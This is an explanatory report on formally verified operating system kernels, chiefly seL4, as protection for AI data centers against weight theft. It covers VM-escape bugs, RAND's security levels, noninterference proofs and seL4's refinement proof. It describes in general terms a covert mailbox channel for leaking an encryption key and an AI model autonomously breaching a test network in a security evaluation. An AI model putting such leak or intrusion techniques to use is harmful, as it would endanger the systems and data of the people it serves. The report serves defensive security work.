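# Formally Verified Operating Systems for Securing AI Compute

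## Operating systems, proofs and what AI data centers need to protect

A formally verified operating system has a core, called the kernel, with a mathematical proof that its code does only what a written specification allows. A computer has checked every step of that proof. The best-known such system, seL4, has had its proof since 2009. People who guard the computers that train and run advanced AI are now interested in these systems because those computers hold files that foreign intelligence services want to copy, and because AI models have become good at finding the programming mistakes that let intruders in.

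### Kernels and hypervisors

A computer runs many programs at once, and most of them should not be able to read or change each other's data. A web browser, for example, should not be able to read a password manager's memory. The kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full privileges, enforces this separation. It controls which program gets the processor and for how long, which regions of memory each program may read or write, and which programs may use the disk, the network card or the graphics chip. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode of the processor and must request these resources from the kernel.

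A hypervisor does a similar job for whole operating systems. It runs several of them on one machine, each inside its own "virtual machine", and keeps them apart. Cloud computing depends on this because two unrelated customers may share one physical server with only the hypervisor separating them. The physical machine is called the host, and each virtual machine is a guest. On Linux servers, the hypervisor, KVM, is part of the Linux kernel.

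Disk encryption, passwords, monitoring software and access logs all depend on programs whose memory the kernel can read and change. An intruder who takes control of the kernel can copy the decryption keys out of memory, switch the monitoring off and tidy up the logs afterwards. Control of the hypervisor is worse, since it usually brings every guest on the machine with it. (Some recent processors can encrypt a guest's memory against the hypervisor. That helps, but then the encryption hardware has to work correctly too.)

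Two bugs from 2026 show how this happens. Fikar's *Zapscape* describes the bug of the same name, a mistake in the part of KVM that tracks guests' memory. It had been there since 2020 and let a guest's administrator take over the entire host.

In August the cloud company Vercel offered a million dollars in prizes to people who could break out of its virtual machines. Paulos Yibelo's *PwnEscape* traces the resulting escape to the way Linux handles network packets. A guest could attach checksum information (numbers for detecting transmission errors) to a packet, and the host's networking code would then rewrite the packet's header after checking it. At first this leaked 32 bytes of the host's memory, but Yibelo's team developed it into full control of a host. Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, adds that the researchers leaked memory from Vercel's live service but achieved the full takeover only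 in their own lab. Because the flaw was in the networking code and not the hypervisor, even a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented the escape.

The networking code mattered because it was part of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In Linux, file systems, network code and device drivers all run inside the kernel with full privileges, so a serious mistake in any of them can compromise the whole system. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the Linux writer sk ran four counting tools on a development version in June 2026 and found about 32.4 million lines of code, or 43.2 million with comments, blank lines and every other file in the source tree. Drivers make up more than half of the total, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. The driver for AMD's graphics chips,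 a kind of chip used to run AI, has 6.35 million lines by sk's count.

A microkernel is a kernel cut down to a few mechanisms, with drivers and other services running outside it as ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has around ten thousand lines of C, while Linux has about three thousand times as many lines.

The ratio somewhat overstates the microkernel's advantage, because a Linux server loads only the drivers for the hardware it has, and a microkernel system still needs drivers outside the kernel. But those drivers run as ordinary programs, so someone who breaks into one gets only that program's powers, not control of the whole machine, provided the hardware also limits what the device can reach. Ten thousand lines is also few enough for people to prove properties of all the code, which nobody has come close to doing for 32 million.

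### Testing and proof

Most programmers gain confidence in code by running it on examples. A very small function shows where that falls short. Suppose a program may use the memory addresses from 0 up to, but not including, some number LIMIT, and it requests that the kernel write a certain number of bytes beginning at a certain address. The kernel has to check the request first. The obvious check is one line:

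`allowed(start, length) = (start + length ≤ LIMIT)`

With LIMIT set to 1,000, the check correctly accepts a request for 10 bytes at address 990. It also correctly rejects a request for 11 bytes at 990 and a request for one byte at 5,000. A tester could add a thousand more cases like these and conclude that the check works.

This check can fail because the processor stores these values as 64-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again at 0. If the start is 2⁶⁴ − 8 and the length is 16, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 8, but the processor computes 8. Since 8 is less than 1,000, the kernel approves the request, and the write begins near the top of the address range, where many systems keep the kernel's own memory. Attackers deliberately look for inputs like this.

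More testing would still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of start and length, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A real kernel is even harder to test, because its behavior depends on the whole sequence of earlier requests.

A proof covers every pair at once, because it treats start and length as unknowns. It needs a specification to prove, and here that is easy to write down: the function should answer yes exactly when start + length is at most LIMIT in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers never wrap round. Anyone who tries to prove this of the one-line version gets stuck at the step from the processor's sum to the true sum. That is where the bug is. A repaired version avoids the addition:

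`allowed(start, length) = (length ≤ LIMIT and start ≤ LIMIT − length)`

Suppose this function returns true. Then length is at most LIMIT, so LIMIT − length is zero or more and the subtraction cannot wrap. Start is at most that difference, and adding length to both sides gives start + length ≤ LIMIT, as the specification requires. Now suppose the exact sum start + length is at most LIMIT. Neither number is negative, so length is at most LIMIT, and subtracting length from both sides of the inequality gives start ≤ LIMIT − length. Both conditions hold, so the function returns true. The function therefore meets the specification for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of start and length.

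Proofs about a whole kernel are long, and people make mistakes in long proofs just as they do in long programs. The field therefore uses proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, which are programs that check the proofs people write in them. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byron Cook of Amazon compares the permitted steps to the rules of chess, since there is a small, fixed set of rules and every step must follow one. The checker rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules.

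So a skeptic can run the checker again instead of trusting whoever wrote the proof, whether that was a professor, a student or an AI model. The skeptic does have to trust the checker, which its designers can keep small, as well as the specification and the proof's assumptions. Cook's example is that a proof about a program normally assumes the processor does what its manual describes. One could also prove that the processor's design is right, but that proof would in turn assume something about physics.

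A proof's value also depends on how much its specification requires. Kathleen Fisher, Cook's fellow guest and at the time head of RAND's cybersecurity work, described a wide range of proofs. At one end is the type checker that every Java programmer uses, which automatically proves that a program never tries, say, to add a number to a function. At the other end is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a proof that its translation preserves the original program's meaning. Fisher said proofs like CompCert's take "PhD-level smarts". Both ends of this range count as formal verification, so calling a system "verified" conveys little unless the specification is also given.

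### What an AI data center has to protect

The most valuable files in an AI data center are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The American research organization RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on them, mostly for economic reasons. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief can also run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

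Training code and the model's architecture are also valuable, but they are harder to keep secret than the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. The architecture is small, and many employees need to know it. An operating system can't stop an engineer from leaving with the architecture in their head, a risk that RAND points out.

User data is whatever people send to the model, such as private questions, medical records or a company's unreleased source code. Unlike the weights, it changes constantly and belongs to someone other than the model's owner.

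AI data centers also need to protect the model's integrity. An attacker who can write to the weights or the training code might plant a hidden behavior or remove a safety measure. These attacks don't require sending any data out, so defenses that only monitor outgoing traffic would miss them.

All four are, at some point, in memory that a kernel controls or on graphics chips that its drivers control, which is the basic reason to care about the kernel.

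### RAND's five security levels

How strong an AI data center's protection must be depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can "likely thwart" attackers of the corresponding class and those below it.

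| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who might carry them out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Major criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
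| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most advanced states, at full effort |

SL4 and SL5 involve some of the same institutions but differ in how much effort they put into an operation. The leading states can run more than a hundred SL4-level operations a year. For an SL5 operation, a state assigns a dedicated team and tailors its research to one target. RAND judged that even the most advanced states do this infrequently.

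RAND's main theme at SL3 is reducing the attack surface, the code and connections an attacker can reach. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and the particular bug is a detail. The same reasoning supports a small trusted computing base.

The scale grades only protection against the theft of weights, and RAND left integrity out of scope. RAND offered the levels as guidance and stated that they were not a compliance regime. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories, and an operating system affects only some of them. A better kernel can stop an intruder's code from spreading through a machine, but it does little against bribery and nothing against an armed break-in.

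RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the study's lead author Sella Nevo, describes the study's levels as a standard that many frontier labs now use. Nevo says the top level is so hard to reach because leading states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks. RAND has since advised the US government and AI companies on data centers that could withstand such attacks.

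### AI-driven attacks in 2026

RAND's classes describe human organizations, and AI is changing what a given attacker can do. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) says that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

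OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, it was news that a model could get through even a small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company network is also a different target from a kernel. Intruders often get through a network using stolen passwords and careless settings, which no kernel proof would fix. The result is therefore better evidence about attackers than about operating systems. It suggests that the persistence and skill that RAND's lower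 classes of attacker lacked may soon cost a few hundred dollars.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 newly published software vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching.

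Attacks have not grown nearly as fast. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Cisco's research unit Talos showing that published vulnerabilities rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks rose 37 percent. This is reassuring for most companies, but less so for an AI company that has to plan for SL5, because such lists contain only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

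Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That seems plausible for software that has stopped changing, but Linux is still changing. It grew by another 563,000 lines between versions 7.1 and 7.2, by sk's count.

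## Deciding what the operating system must guarantee

Before proving a kernel secure, someone has to choose what to prove. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) divides the work into four stages, of which only the last is purely mathematical: find out what security a community of users needs, state that need as a formal requirement, model the system they use, and prove that the model meets the requirement.

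### From memory safety to availability

Memory safety is the weakest property that people commonly prove. Code is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it and never uses memory it has already given back. This rules out buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than the program left room for and overwrites the adjacent memory. But a memory-safe kernel could still leave an old decryption key in a page of memory and give that page to the next program that requests memory.

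Functional correctness, meaning that the code does only what its specification allows, is much stronger. It normally includes memory safety, because no sensible specification allows stray writes. It also rules out every attack that relies on the code departing from its specification, as it does in most of what people call bugs. An attacker can still exploit behavior that the specification permits but shouldn't, such as letting any program read any file.

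Integrity means that a program can change another program's data only where the policy permits it. On an AI server, this would stop a hijacked web service from editing the model weights or disabling a monitor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, describe the version that holds for seL4: the running program's capabilities must authorize every change it makes to the system. (A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder specific rights to a specific object.)

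Confidentiality means that a program can't learn another program's data unless the policy permits it. It is the most important property for preventing the theft of weights. It is harder to state than integrity because a single run may not reveal a violation. A full record of one run is enough to tell whether the web service overwrote the weights. But if the kernel returns "try again later" to the web service, the record of that run isn't enough to tell whether the reply leaked anything. The reply leaked information if it would have been different had the secret been different, so a definition of confidentiality has to compare two runs.

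Availability means that each program gets the memory and processor time promised to it, whatever the others do. It rules out denial-of-service attacks, including one in which an intruder keeps the processor so busy that the monitoring software falls behind. Availability usually comes last in the list of guarantees, but it doesn't include confidentiality in the way that functional correctness includes memory safety. The two goals tend to conflict. A kernel that halts as soon as the machine starts has perfect integrity and confidentiality, since nothing ever happens on it, but it has no availability. A buyer therefore needs at least one guarantee that the kernel does something useful.

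The seL4 developers worked up through most of this list. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report proofs of functional correctness, access control and confidentiality, along with an upper bound on how long the kernel's operations can take. An operating system needs such a bound to guarantee processor time.

### Noninterference

The standard definition of confidentiality is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced. They treat the computer as a machine whose users, who may be people or programs, issue commands. Each command moves the machine to its next state, and in each state each user sees some output. A history is a list of commands, with the user who issued each one.

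Now pick an observer `u` and a group `G` of other users. Take any history `w`, delete every command that came from `G`, and run what is left from the same starting state. `G` does not interfere with `u` if, for every possible history `w`,

`view(u, run(w)) = view(u, run(w without G's commands))`

Here `run(w)` is the state the machine reaches after `w`, and `view(u, s)` is what `u` sees in state `s`. The formula means that the observer sees exactly what they would have seen if the others had done nothing.

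The definition rules out any trick that changes what the observer sees, including one that nobody has thought of yet, because any such trick will break the equation for some history. Older security rules stated which users could "observe" or "alter" which files, but never defined those terms precisely. Rushby (1992) points out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that an obviously insecure system could therefore satisfy the rules.

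There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check the equation one history at a time. Goguen and Meseguer's second paper on the subject solved this with what they called an unwinding theorem, and Rushby gives a clean version. Write `s ~ t` when the states `s` and `t` look alike to the observer, and `step(s, c)` for the state that follows when command `c` runs in state `s`. Three conditions are enough:

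1. If `s ~ t`, the observer sees the same output in both states.
2. If `s ~ t`, the states still look alike after the same command runs in each: `step(s, c) ~ step(t, c)`.
3. If `c` comes from a user who may not influence the observer, nothing appears to happen: `s ~ step(s, c)`.

We can see why these conditions suffice by comparing two machines that start in the same state, one running the full history and the other the shortened one. When both histories contain the next command, both machines run it, and by condition 2 they still look alike to the observer. When the next command is one of the deleted ones, only the first machine runs it, and by condition 3 the observer can't tell. The machines therefore look alike after every command, however long the history, so by condition 1 their outputs are equal. Whoever writes the proof for a kernel now has to examine each kind of kernel call once,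 instead of every sequence of calls.

### Two partitions and a mailbox

Suppose one server runs two partitions, which are groups of programs with their own separate memory. One of them, Weights, holds the model. The other, Network, faces the internet, and attackers may well control it. The only permitted channel carries requests inward:

`Network → Weights: permitted`
`Weights → Network: forbidden`

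The kernel provides the channel as a mailbox with room for one message. In the obvious design, Network calls the kernel to send a message. If the mailbox is empty, the kernel stores the message and returns "sent". If it is occupied, the kernel leaves it unchanged and returns "full". When Weights reads the message, the mailbox becomes empty again.

That is a reasonable specification, and most programmers would want the "full" answer. Suppose the code meets it exactly, with a proof of functional correctness. Network can't read a single byte of Weights' memory. The kernel still leaks, as two short histories show:

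| History | Kernel's answer to the last message |
| --- | --- |
| Network sends A; Weights reads; Network sends B | "sent" |
| Network sends A; Network sends B | "full" |

The lower history is the upper one with Weights' command deleted, and Network gets a different answer. Malicious code inside Weights could use this difference to leak a secret to Network, reading the mailbox to signal a 1 and leaving it full to signal a 0. At a thousand messages a second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key.

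The step conditions show that a proof of noninterference would fail however we define Network's view. If the view excludes the state of the mailbox, a full mailbox and an empty one look the same to Network until it sends a message and gets a different answer in each case, which breaks condition 2. If the view includes the state of the mailbox, Weights changes that view whenever it reads from the mailbox, which breaks condition 3.

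A different mailbox, in which the kernel always overwrites the old message and answers "sent", does satisfy the policy. Network can then observe only its own memory and the kernel's answers. Sending has the same visible result in any two states that look the same to Network, and reading changes nothing Network can observe, so all three conditions hold. However, requests can be lost if Weights is slow, and Network gets no indication when this happens. Designers can limit the losses by agreeing in advance on a request rate that Weights can keep up with.

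The two partitions also share a processor. If the kernel gave Network whatever time Weights left unused, Network could count its turns and work out how busy the model was. The original seL4 scheduler did not isolate partitions from each other, so Murray and colleagues added one that gives each partition a fixed slot in a fixed rota. In the policy, the scheduler may then influence both partitions, and neither may influence the scheduler. (A model without a clock still leaves out how long each operation takes, so the proof says little about timing channels.)

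Real kernels have had the same problem as the toy mailbox. In seL4's synchronous messaging, a sender waits until the receiver is ready, so information also flows from receiver to sender. Deletion creates a less obvious channel. The kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, so what happens in one partition can depend on which capabilities another partition holds. Murray and colleagues write that some of the channels their proof uncovered surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. They restricted how the system starts up so that these features can't be used across partitions.

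A specification can also allow leaks by leaving a choice open. For example, it might require only that a request for memory return some free page. Code that always returns the lowest-numbered free page meets this specification, but it also reveals to Network roughly how much memory Weights is using. Functional correctness allows the code to make an open choice in any way, including one that depends on a secret. Murray and colleagues found several such choices in seL4's specification and had to specify them exactly before they could prove confidentiality.

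So far the model can receive requests and can't answer them. Simply permitting `Weights → Network` would solve that, but it would permit everything, including sending the weights themselves as an answer. The usual solution is a third partition, here called Gate, which passes answers on:

`Network → Weights → Gate → Network`

with the direct route from Weights to Network still forbidden. The plain definition of noninterference can't express this. Deleting Weights' commands changes the answers that Network gets, so the definition rejects the system even if every answer went through Gate. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory repair, which is to delete only those commands by Weights that no Gate command follows.

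Rushby's own example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Readable messages enter on one side, and everything that comes out on the other must have passed through either the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. Rushby adds in a footnote that what those two components must do is a separate problem. Likewise, the policy here doesn't specify what Gate must do, so a Gate that forwards everything it receives still satisfies it.

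### The wrong specification

Murray and colleagues list three ways in which published security proofs have failed: the proof was invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was too weak or didn't mean what people thought it did. Machine checking has nearly eliminated invalid proofs, but it doesn't prevent people from choosing the wrong property. Even experts make this mistake, and with statements short enough to fit on a page. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original method for handling channels like Gate was incorrect, as they later recognized, and argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also wrong.

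In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected this problem to become the main one as AI took over writing proofs. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds goes further and argues that for most software, no one can write a precise, coherent specification today, whatever the budget. A web browser, for example, has user manuals, test suites and thousands of pages of standards, but they contradict each other and leave gaps. Galois, which does verification for clients, spent several years formalizing the PDF format for the US defense research agency DARPA. The result didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do. Dodds writes that most files in a large collection of PDFs are neither clearly valid nor clearly bad.

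The security firm Runtime Verification worries more about existing specifications that nobody has reviewed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real code or whether the specification captures what people want. In tests they cite, AI models wrote formal models of real distributed systems. Nearly all the formal models were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46 percent on conformance to the actual code. When asked to model one widely used program, Claude more or less reproduced the specification in the appendix of the paper describing the program's algorithm.

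Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and name the proven properties instead. When researchers spent years on a proof and staked their reputations on it, readers could assume that the property was worth proving. AI has removed that assurance, and Keles guesses that it has multiplied the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. For the server above, meeting Keles's standard would mean stating that Weights can't influence Network except through Gate, that the proof doesn't cover timing, and that nobody has proved anything about what Gate lets through.

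The objection to relying on specifications dates back to at least 1982, when Goguen and Meseguer argued with critics who thought social scrutiny could substitute for formal proof. Two of those critics, DeMillo and Lipton, have renewed their case in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), this time against AI-written mathematics.

One reply is to prove something narrower. The computer scientist Panchekha observes that nobody knows enough to prove that a neutron-therapy machine cures cancer, but one can prove that its beam switches on and off when it should. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of compression software, where one short requirement guarantees a great deal: compressing any data and then decompressing it must return exactly the original. Narrow properties can also be proved at scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software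 verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of chosen security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The other reply is that a kernel is an unusually good case for formal specification, and Dodds agrees on this point. Dodds lists what useful specifications tend to have in common: simple mathematics, ease of reasoning, a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it, agreement among designers and users, and stability when the system changes. Microkernels fit this description, as do compilers and cryptographic libraries. Keles argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users, which also suggests that kernels are a good case. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, broadly favors formally verified tools and software, despite regarding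 a proof that synthetic DNA is safe for humans as far beyond the state of the art.

These replies seem right about kernels, although a kernel that is easier to specify can still have a long specification. When Murray and colleagues wrote, seL4's functional specification ran to 4,970 lines, against 8,830 lines of C, and few buyers would read that much. But a noninterference theorem proved about the specification is far shorter, so an outside reviewer can concentrate on the theorem and its conditions. Gate is harder to specify. It is nearer the users and would need a rule for which language model outputs give too much away, and nobody can write that rule as precisely as the mailbox policy.

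### Signs of a bad specification, and checks

Some bad specifications have recognizable flaws. Tolmach and Klaus warn of promises too weak to be useful, assumptions that nothing can satisfy, and rules that hold only because the situation they cover never arises. Their example of an impossible assumption starts with the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI tool translated this into formal language and made x a whole number without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

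For a kernel, the corresponding check is to find at least one real configuration that meets all the theorem's conditions. If no machine could start in such a state, the theorem would be true but would not protect any system.

Weak promises are harder to spot by reading. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) examined a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified. The specification for adding an entry to a table stated what happened on success and on failure, but not when failure was allowed, so code that always failed would have passed. Another algorithm was supposed to connect every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight, but its specification accepted wrong answers.

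They found these gaps by having agents write tiny examples and try to prove the expected result from the specification alone. The proof fails if the specification is too weak. The first round exposed gaps in 8 algorithms and none in the other 44, though Swamy and Lahiri caution that examples this small can miss gaps. In a suitable example for the mailbox, Network would send A, Weights would read before Network sends anything else, and the expected result would be that Weights gets A. That result couldn't be proved from a specification that allows the kernel to halt at startup, because Weights might never get A.

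A reviewer can also try the specification on a design that ought to fail, such as the mailbox that returns "full". If that design can still be proved to meet the specification, the specification is missing something. To check the formal model against the code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same automatically generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mismatches with little effort but doesn't prove that the model and the code agree.

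AI can do much of this work, but leaving the final review to it would be a mistake for now. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. The AI judges reviewing them missed a quarter of the failures.

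## Proving a kernel correct: seL4 step by step

Proving a kernel correct means proving that its code meets its specification. The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel that a research group in Sydney designed with a proof in mind. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes what the group believed was the first functional correctness proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They finished the proof on July 29, 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that the proof assistant Isabelle accepts in place of a missing proof. The seL4 Foundation still celebrates the date in its *seL4 News*.

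### What seL4 does and what it leaves to other programs

seL4 has no files, no network connections and almost no drivers. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes". It provides threads (running programs), the memory spaces they run in, ways for them to communicate, control over processor time, and delivery of signals from the hardware.

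Programs reach nearly all of this through capabilities. The kernel stores each program's capabilities in kernel memory, so the program can use them but can't forge new ones. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes six system calls, the requests a program can make of the kernel. Five require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

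Suppose a web server needs a file. It has no capability to the disk, but it has one for sending messages to an endpoint, a meeting point in the kernel where a file server is waiting. The kernel passes the message directly to the file server without storing it, along with a number, called a badge, from the web server's capability. The web server can't change its badge, so the file server can use it to identify the client.

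Drivers are ordinary programs too, except for the timer driver, which runs inside the kernel. When a network card raises an interrupt (a signal that it needs attention), the kernel blocks further interrupts from the card, notifies the driver, and unblocks them when the driver acknowledges the interrupt.

seL4 handles memory in a more unusual way. At startup the kernel sets aside what it needs for its own fixed data and gives the first program capabilities for all the remaining memory, which is called "untyped". To create a thread, a program must hand over some of its untyped memory, which the kernel converts into a thread record. A program therefore can't exhaust the kernel's memory by creating thousands of threads, because it would run out of its own first. This design also shortened the proof, because the group had to prove that the kernel converts memory safely, but not that programs allocate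 it sensibly.

### Designing for the proof

Kernel programmers tend to start from the hardware, while people who write proofs tend to start from a simple model. To suit both, the Sydney group first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. They connected this prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real programs on it, and a tool translated the same Haskell code into Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell programs need a support library much bigger than seL4 itself, and the group did not want to verify that too.

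Concurrency, where several activities overlap in time, was the hardest thing to keep out. Suppose the kernel does step A and then step B, and B relies on something A set up. If other code can run in between, the proof has to show that none of it disturbs A's work. The group verified seL4 for one processor core and kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs. At a few chosen points, the kernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it abandons the current call, handles the interrupt, and restarts the call from the beginning.

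Most calls are too short to need such points. Deleting an object can take much longer, so the kernel records its progress in the last capability to that object. The developers call this capability a zombie.

Most calls also have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, then carries out the request. Because the second phase can't fail, neither the code nor the proof has to cover undoing a half-finished change.

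The programmers also accepted restrictions on their C. They gave up `goto`, calls through function pointers, and the common practice of taking the address of a local variable.

These choices slowed the kernel only slightly. In 2009, sending a message one way took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-written assembly code in a related kernel on the same board. The 224-cycle figure came from an optimized route through the kernel, called the "fast path", that the proof did not yet cover. The group later proved that it gives the same results as the ordinary route. An attempt to verify a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles in the 1970s had needed simplifications that made the kernel about ten times slower.

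### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. These descriptions differ, for example, in how they specify the scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run.

| Level | How it chooses the next thread | Size in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready, or idle | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
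| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | The same search, using arrays and pointers | 8,700 lines of C, or 15,000 lines once translated into Isabelle |
| Compiled binary | Machine instructions for that search | Outside the 2009 proof |

The proof linking the two specifications took 110,000 lines, and the proof linking the executable specification to the C code took 55,000. With libraries and supporting tools, the total was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. According to Heiser, it has since passed a million.

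The link between levels is refinement. A behavior is a record of one run, showing the sequence of states that programs outside the kernel can observe. One description refines another if every behavior of the first is also a behavior of the second. The two main theorems of 2009 are the two inclusions in this line:

`behaviors(C code) ⊆ behaviors(executable spec) ⊆ behaviors(abstract spec)`

Any property that holds for every behavior the abstract specification allows also holds for every behavior of the C code. To show that the C code never makes a certain kind of change, a researcher can therefore work with the abstract specification, which is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. The theorems also cover hostile programs, because in the model, user programs can do anything to the memory they can reach.

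A program with no behaviors would satisfy inclusion, so the group also proved that the kernel never crashes and that every call eventually returns. As the table shows, the abstract scheduler is always allowed to idle, so a kernel that never ran a user's program would still refine the abstract specification. Only inclusion in the executable specification rules out such a kernel.

### Forward simulation on one system call

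The group proved the two inclusions by forward simulation, which compares one step at a time, much as Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding conditions do for noninterference. The example here is a simplified version of the call that changes a thread's priority.

Suppose two threads, Web and Monitor, are ready to run, both with priority 5. The abstract state `σ` records only which threads are ready. The concrete state `s` also has a queue for each priority:

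`σ: ready = {Web, Monitor}`
`s: queue[5] = [Web, Monitor], queue[7] = []`

A relation `R` ties the two levels together. In this example, `R(σ, s)` holds when the same threads are ready in both. Now a program with the right capability raises Monitor to priority 7. The C code takes Monitor out of its old queue, puts it in the new one and records the new priority:

`s′: queue[5] = [Web], queue[7] = [Monitor]`

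Forward simulation requires an abstract step to match every concrete step:

`if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)`

The person writing the proof has to supply `σ′`. Here it is `σ`, because the abstract specification has no priorities and the same two threads are ready as before.

Next the kernel chooses a thread, and the C code takes Monitor from the front of the highest non-empty queue. The abstract specification allows any ready thread, and Monitor is one of them, so the matching `σ′` is the state in which Monitor runs. The two levels start out related and every step keeps them related, so every run of the C code, however long, has a matching abstract run, which is the inclusion we wanted.

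That second step assumed that whatever is at the front of a queue is a ready thread, which `R` doesn't guarantee. Suppose a programmer had updated Monitor's priority and forgotten to move it to the matching queue. Monitor would sit in queue 5 with a recorded priority of 7. When someone later deleted Monitor, the kernel would try to remove it from queue 7, and queue 5 would still point to the memory where Monitor used to be. The next time the scheduler reached that entry, it would treat whatever was in that memory as a thread.

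### Invariants

The missing fact is an invariant, a property that holds in every state the kernel can reach. The proof shows that the property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. The simulation argument can then assume it. For the scheduler, the invariant is that each entry in a queue is a ready thread with that queue's priority.

Proving invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in linking the two specifications. One reason is that the group had to check every operation against every invariant, since even code unrelated to scheduling could damage a scheduling queue by writing through a bad pointer. Some invariants also fail temporarily. Inserting an item into a linked list, for example, means changing several pointers in turn, and the list is malformed until the last one is in place.

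The group proved more than 150 invariants. The simplest are that kernel objects never overlap in memory and that a reference to a thread always points to a thread. Others concern lists, for example that a list has no loops or that its backward links match its forward ones. The invariants that took the most effort to prove are specific to seL4's algorithms, and deletion is the best example.

Before a program reuses a region of memory, the kernel has to be sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be far too slow. Instead, the kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities, recording which came from which, and checks whether the region's own capability has any children. That takes a single pointer comparison. The argument that it is enough runs roughly as follows:

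1. If an object still contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. Any capability to an object inside the region descends from the region's capability.
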